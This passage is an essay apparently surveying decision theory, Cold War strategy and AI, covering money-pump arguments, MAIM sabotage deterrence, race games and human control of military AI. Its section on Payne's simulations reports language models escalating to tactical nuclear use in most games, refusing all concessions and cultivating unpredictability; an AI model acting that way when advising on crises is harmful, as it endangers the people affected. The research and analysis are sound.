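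*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses a case from Sartre to explain a standard test for whether two options are equally good. A student must choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Suppose he learns that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he thought, but he is still torn. The options were not exactly equal, because if they had been, this improvement would have made joining the better choice. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal.

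A utility function can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. The problem also arises in methods for training AI on human choices. Many of these methods assume that the probability of choosing an option *c* is

*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* E[*U*(*c*)])

where *U* is the person's utility and *β* measures how reliably they choose the better option. If the student picks each option half the time, the formula gives them equal utility. If he then prefers the improved version of fighting to the original 73% of the time, the formula predicts that he will also prefer it to staying at home 73% of the time. In fact he may still be split evenly.

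Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that preferences leave out reasons. A record that someone chose one film over another doesn't show whether they did so because the film was funnier, more beautiful or just shorter, so it is a poor guide to their next choice. The researchers propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options by several standards, then combines those judgements as far as possible, which can leave some options unranked. Finally, the person decides.

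In practice, a single score is often good enough. People trade comfort against price when they book a flight, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people will usually put their values on one scale for a narrow task. The objection is stronger against a general-purpose system that acts for someone across their whole life.

### Does an intelligent agent have to maximise?

Some AI researchers have argued that an advanced AI will maximise expected utility whatever its designers intend, because any other way of choosing would let others exploit it. Bales (2023) examines this argument in detail in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*

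Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each improvement. It starts with an apple.

1. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana.
2. It pays a penny to swap the banana for a carrot.
3. It pays a penny to swap the carrot for an apple.

The agent has its apple back and is three pence poorer, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent's preferences break transitivity, one of the conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In the version Bales uses, the other conditions are completeness (the agent can rank any two options or call them equal), continuity (a small enough risk of something worse can be worth taking for something better) and independence, which Allais's subjects broke.

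The full argument has three more steps. If a money pump exists for each condition, only an agent that meets all four is safe from exploitation. Developers will work hard to make AI competent, and a competent agent doesn't let others drain its money. So an advanced AI will meet the conditions and act as if it maximised expected utility.

Bales thinks the argument fails. Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that breaks this condition might pay a penny to avoid any risk of disaster, however tiny, which may be foolish but isn't a guaranteed loss.

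Completeness is also disputed. Suppose an agent, like Sartre's student, can't rank fighting against staying at home, and holds the improved version of fighting. Since it doesn't prefer either, it might swap that for staying at home, and then swap staying at home for the original version of fighting, which is worse than what it started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the agent can avoid this loss, without having to rank every pair of options, by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness still works if the aim is only to predict behaviour.

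He also doubts that competence requires immunity to money pumps. Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company board. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board decides by majority vote, so its preferences go in a circle, like those of the agent with the fruit. Companies face fierce competition and still vote this way, presumably because traders seldom get the chance to exploit it or because voting has other advantages. Most real exploitation uses lies, threats or better information, and perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against those. Making an AI fully consistent would also take effort and computing power that might do more good elsewhere.

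Even if the argument worked, we could predict very little from it. The agent with the fruit might like a banana first, a carrot next and an apple after that, and value each change at more than a penny. Its behaviour would then maximise its utility. With enough freedom to choose the utilities, an observer can describe any behaviour as maximising utility, including doing nothing.

Bales concludes that developers' efforts will probably push AI towards consistent preferences, especially in common situations where others could exploit it. This is reasonable but gives little reassurance about safety, because an AI could pursue a harmful goal effectively while occasionally breaking one of the theory's conditions. Bales himself suggests that an AI's likely goals may matter more than whether it fits the theory exactly.

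### Written rules and learned behaviour

The Cold War rationalists wanted rules that someone could write down, but nobody wrote down the rules a language model follows when it answers a parent worried about a child's fever. Each step in the model's calculations is definite, as in Markov's account of an algorithm, but the steps are multiplications and additions of learned numbers, and none of them is a rule about fevers. The model learned from an enormous number of examples, and nobody can fully state what it learned. In this respect it is more like Kuhn's trainee scientists than a clerk adding up columns. Critics who apply the history to AI therefore have to say which part of the process they mean.

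The criticism applies most clearly to the training objective. Recht describes machine learning as filling in a missing column of a spreadsheet. The researcher tries many formulas on rows where the answer is known and keeps the most accurate one. Language models learn to predict text in a broadly similar way, and further training then rewards answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. At each stage somebody chooses the measure, and as with the cheap diet, it may leave out something people care about.

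This history also applies to benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark needs questions with answers that someone can mark, so a high score is evidence of how well a system answers questions of that kind. How well the score predicts performance on other work depends on how similar that work is to the test.

Optimising a model's training doesn't make the model an optimiser, just as Russell and Subramanian's best program need not calculate utilities. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an AI Frontiers article co-written by Peter Salib, makes this point. It says that language models don't look like maximisers of any kind, because they learned largely by imitating people, but warns that newer models, which get further training on problems with checkable answers, might move back towards the strange strategies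 of game-playing programs. Wang, who argues that agents designed as optimisers can't recognise incommensurable options, also says that this doesn't carry over directly to language models, which can tell their users that a choice is hard.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says it wants Claude to do more than follow rules. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, says that clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder for manipulators to get around, but fail in situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement, but it keeps a small number of absolute prohibitions and tries to explain the rules it does impose. Amanda Askell told Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, that the purpose is to explain what matters so that Claude can use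 good judgement in difficult cases.

One of their reasons is that training a model on a thin rule could affect its behaviour far beyond the cases the rule covers. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this wouldn't help the person, Claude might learn more broadly to put protecting itself before helping anyone.

Most of this is closer to Benedict's Rule than to a decision table. Where Askell and colleagues do favour firm rules, their reasons are close to those of the Cold War rationalists, since they want predictability when errors would do great harm. The document is evidence of what Anthropic is aiming for, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic also uses the document in training, so even Claude's judgement comes from a process that adjusts a model towards a target.

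### Which tasks can machines learn to win?

Recht's claim about scorable tasks fits the history of computer chess. In his account, attempts to copy the expertise of human players failed to produce a champion program. Programmers succeeded with large amounts of computing power, a search through possible moves, and self-play, from which programs learned to estimate how good a position was. They did not need to turn a grandmaster's judgement into rules, because the programs could learn from the result of each game.

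Developers now use a similar approach well beyond games. Salib's essay in AI Frontiers likens the further training of language models on mathematics to the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games. By checking only the final answer, developers can train a model to choose a promising way to solve a mathematics problem, which seems to require expert judgement. They can't do this when there is no answer to check, as is often the case when deciding whether a frail patient should have a risky operation.

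A clear score doesn't guarantee that optimisation will work either. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. Engineers can measure whether those instructions are correct, how fast they run and how much memory they use. Yet compilers mostly improve a program piece by piece with rules of thumb, because searching for the best version of the whole program would take too long. This counts against a simple reading of Recht, that optimisation can take over any task people can measure.

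The move from board games to mathematics suggests that the range of tasks machines can learn is widening. Recht allows for this. In his account, engineers keep trying to extend the sweet spot, as they have with self-driving cars, even though nobody can define a good driver in a clean statistical way. But this makes his claim hard to use as a forecast. If people can only find out whether a task is in the sweet spot by building a machine that does it, they cannot name in advance the tasks that will stay outside.

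His point about disagreement holds up better because it doesn't depend on what machines can do. With a better diagnostic system, a hospital could predict more accurately which patients will benefit from a scarce treatment. It would still have to decide whether to give the treatment to the sickest patients or those most likely to recover.

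## How is this history used to question AI strategy?

Cold War theorists saw superpowers as rational actors, and writers on AI strategy still often treat the United States and China as two players in a game. Their critics look back to nuclear strategy, the most dangerous problem to which theorists applied this thinking.

### From commanders to decision theorists

In the early Cold War, authority over nuclear strategy passed from experienced military commanders to what Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, calls "blackboard consultants". They were experts in abstract decision theory, and anyone who didn't know the theory found it hard to join the debate. Amadae draws on "How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind" and titles this part of her chapter "How Rationality Lost Its Mind". She thinks the change removed understanding from strategy, because a theory that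 makes rational choice algorithmic doesn't need a decision-maker who understands what the decision means.

Her main example is the problem of making a threat believable. Under mutual assured destruction, each side deters the other by threatening to retaliate after a nuclear attack. But once the attack has happened, retaliation would kill millions of people and save nobody. A government that weighs only consequences would have no reason to retaliate, and an enemy who knows this has no reason to fear the threat.

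Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle has the same structure. Someone offers a person a million dollars if they intend today to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make them ill for a day, and once they have the money, they have no reason to drink it. Because they can foresee this, it is hard to see how they could form the intention.

According to Amadae, strategists concluded that a threat would be credible only if the country prepared to fight and win a nuclear war at every level, starting with small battlefield weapons. This posture is nicknamed NUTS, for nuclear utilization targeting selection. She says it had prevailed in American policy by 1980, while most citizens still believed the weapons existed only to deter an attack. She also rejects what she takes to be the book's conclusion, that mindless rationality and the fear of nuclear war faded together. Thousands of warheads remain on alert,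 and scholars now apply game theory to everything from evolution to constitutional design.

Amadae shows that game theory and nuclear policy suited each other, but showing that one produced the other is harder. She allows that the arms industry and politicians' wish to look strong may have contributed to the policy. She also names three experts in game theory, Thomas Schelling, Robert Jervis and Steven Brams, who wanted smaller arsenals and respected the taboo on using nuclear weapons. If experts in the same theory could support opposite policies, much depended on their assumptions.

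### What assumptions does a military system contain?

Elkus (2015), in *The Importance of History in Technology and Security Policy Analysis*, draws a practical lesson from those disagreements. He cites the book three times, but relies on the historian Lawrence Freedman for his main historical point, that no single idea of rationality dominated the Cold War. Since designers can build different ideas of rationality into their machines, Elkus advises officials, before they trust a system's answers, to ask what its designers assumed about the situation it would face.

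One of his examples is a program that used game theory to schedule random police patrols on public transport in Los Angeles. People are bad at behaving randomly, and fare dodgers can exploit a pattern. The program makes sense if fare dodgers weigh the risk of getting caught. It would help less with passengers who can't work the ticket machine, so an official would need to know which problem the city has.

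Slayton's *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) raises a worry close to Amadae's, though its text doesn't name the book. Slayton warns that intelligent machines can draw people into a narrow task that defeats the wider purpose. Drone operators look for threats using grainy video, electronic signals and assumptions about what suspicious behaviour looks like. Some have mistaken armed men on their way to a wedding for attackers, in a region where people fire guns to celebrate. Some have also assumed that families praying at dawn were jihadists.

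Slayton objects to calling these operator errors. The operators were doing their job, which was designed on the assumption that technology could identify enemies across great physical and cultural distances. Each killing could count as a success by the operation's measure and still turn a population against the United States. Better cameras might prevent some mistakes, but operators would still need to know what gunfire means at a wedding.

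### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The AI strategy that draws most directly on nuclear deterrence is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes it as a way to stop any one country from gaining dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that tries should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could start with spying, then escalate to secretly degrading the AI's training, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, missile strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

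Hendrycks and his co-authors say this situation already exists. A rival has reason to act because it could face a dominant enemy if the project succeeds, or an AI that nobody controls if it fails. They also think a state can't easily protect its project, since burying a large data centre would add years to construction and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.

The argument has the form of a short game, though it doesn't include a table of payoffs. State A decides whether to race, and if it does, State B decides whether to sabotage the project. The numbers that follow are invented.

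| | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | 0 |
| A races and B sabotages | −2 | −1 |
| A races and B waits | 10 | −10 |

If A races, B sabotages because it would rather lose 1 than 10. A can foresee this and prefers 0 to −2, so it holds back and B has no need to sabotage.

The table leaves out the possibility that sabotage starts a war. Suppose the chance of this is *q*, and a war would cost B 100. B's expected payoff from sabotage is then

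−1(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = −1 − 99*q*

which is better than −10 only if *q* is below 1/11, or about 9%. If B also thinks there is only a 50% chance that A's project is dangerous, waiting costs it 5 on average, and *q* has to be below about 4%. Above that, B will wait, and A, knowing this, can race. The threat then fails for the same reason as the threat of nuclear retaliation in Amadae's account.

Published critics have focused on escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that this kind of deterrence threatens military conflict. It adds that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

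"How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind" is not about AI strategy, but other objections follow from its argument. Nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate *q*, and Rapoport made the same complaint about the probability of nuclear war. The game also treats each state as one player. In practice, a company may be building the AI, an intelligence agency may want to sabotage a rival's, and a president may hear about both late and under stress, so the same rules may not fit all three.

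MAIM also depends on states being able to see one another's progress. A better training method might fit on a few pages, which would make it easier to hide than a data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, but they also recommend cyberattacks that leave few traces because training runs are already unpredictable. A state whose training run fails may then be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary fault. It could retaliate against a country that did nothing, or miss a warning.

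Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipate some of this. They want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a project without revealing its secrets. They call setting thresholds and watching rivals "wicked problems", which need constant adjustment and have no final solution. That leaves a good deal to judgement. Their claim that MAIM is already the default is harder to defend, because the threat would not be clear enough to work until these measures were in place.

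### Is a race self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also treat states as rational but reach a different conclusion about what they should do. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes both assumptions should be afraid to race, but they don't argue that either is true.

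If superintelligence could defeat any army, a rival might attack to stop its development, and losing control of it would be catastrophic. Even if it stayed under control, the few people who ran it would have overwhelming power over their own country, so an American victory could end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. They prefer a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. With their illustrative payoffs, it looks like this:

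| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 2 |
| **A races** | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If B races, A does better to race. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one where both sides hold back and one where both race, so diplomats need to give each side enough confidence that the other will hold back, mainly through inspections.

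How confident A must be that B will hold back depends on what each outcome is worth. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *r*, holding back is worth 10*r* on average and racing is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + *r*. A should hold back if *r* is above 1/9. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, this would still be a trust dilemma, but a far more difficult one, because *r* would have to be above 1/2.

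Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. American leaders think the United States has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An inspection regime that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse the decision. The case for cooperation therefore depends partly on whether inspections work, which no one can determine from a payoff table.

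Their warning about democracy also raises a problem for their own model. If a few officials could gain from a victory that ruins everyone else, "the United States" is no longer one player with one set of payoffs. This is the critics' objection to treating states as unified, but here people using game theory raise it.

### In defence of formal strategy

The comparison also shows how a formal model can help. MAIM and *The Manhattan Trap* both predict that states may attack a rival's project. Under MAIM, the threat of attack keeps the peace, while *The Manhattan Trap* treats an attack as a reason to expect war. Writing the problem as a game shows that much of the disagreement is about whether leaders believe the threat and whether a limited attack would stay limited, so people can argue about those questions directly. In the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI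 cold war*, Sebastien Laye, an AI entrepreneur who doubts the nuclear analogy, still calls MAIM a valuable scaffold for thinking.

Some of the best criticism of Cold War models also came from people who used them. Schelling distrusted zero-sum games, which cannot represent a war that both sides would lose or a bargain that leaves both safer. As Elkus points out, Schelling combined abstract thought experiments with history and psychology. This approach led him to support arms reductions in stages, with each side watching the other. Morgenstern also doubted the emphasis on conflict, and lectured on arms control. These cases count against blaming game theory for every hard-line policy.

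### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can now replace the rational leaders in these models with AI systems. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, to represent an accident, and told only that model.

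At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident pushed GPT-5.2 beyond an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The models often sounded like Cold War strategists. They discussed credibility and reputation, and Gemini deliberately built a reputation for being unpredictable. It is less clear whether they reasoned like game theorists. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 saw that opponents were exploiting its restraint, but it kept holding back and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won 75% of the time. Payne suspects that training on human feedback had made it prefer to avoid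 escalation, and that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this preference, though he can't prove this from outside OpenAI.

The switch may be consistent with game theory. A known last round removes the future rewards of restraint, as Nash's argument about the 100-round game shows, and expected utility theory allows a player to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning. But when two copies of Claude played each other and two copies of GPT-5.2 did the same, all began with high credibility, yet one game ended in a knockout in 7 turns and the other went 40 turns without either side using a nuclear weapon. To predict a crisis, someone would need to know which model was advising each side as well as the balance of forces.

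The high rate of escalation is partly due to how Payne built the game. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and gained more of it when the gap between the two sides' actions was bigger. This made the contest zero-sum, the structure that Schelling distrusted. RAND's two war games of the 1950s had already shown how much the design of a simulation can affect its players' restraint.

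Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Newer models have since replaced the three he tested. His results are a good reason to test any model that will advise on a crisis, both with and without deadlines, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a real crisis would turn nuclear.

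### Does a human presence secure judgement?

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a narrower understanding, that AI shouldn't launch major strikes on its own, and notes that neither government has explained how it will work.

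The difference matters because an officer who approves a target selected by a machine would satisfy the narrower version, even with only a minute to decide and no other information. Slayton's drone operators were human, and they still killed people based on a flawed set of assumptions. Herbert Simon's rehearsal with index cards also had a person at every step, but none of them needed to understand the result.

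Deterrence also gives governments a reason to remove people from the decision to retaliate. Payne cites research by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system would carry it out, because nobody can lose their nerve at the last moment. A machine that is certain to retaliate solves the credibility problem that Amadae describes, but it makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

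A person may contribute something other than calculation. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that language models may lack anything like it. Osgood thought fear made leaders worse at considering their options. Both could be right, since a frightened leader may think less clearly and still refuse to launch. But a leader can refuse only if the system leaves time to do so. To protect human judgement, the two governments would have to settle how long a person has to decide, what evidence that person sees besides the machine's recommendation, and whether they can reject the recommendation.
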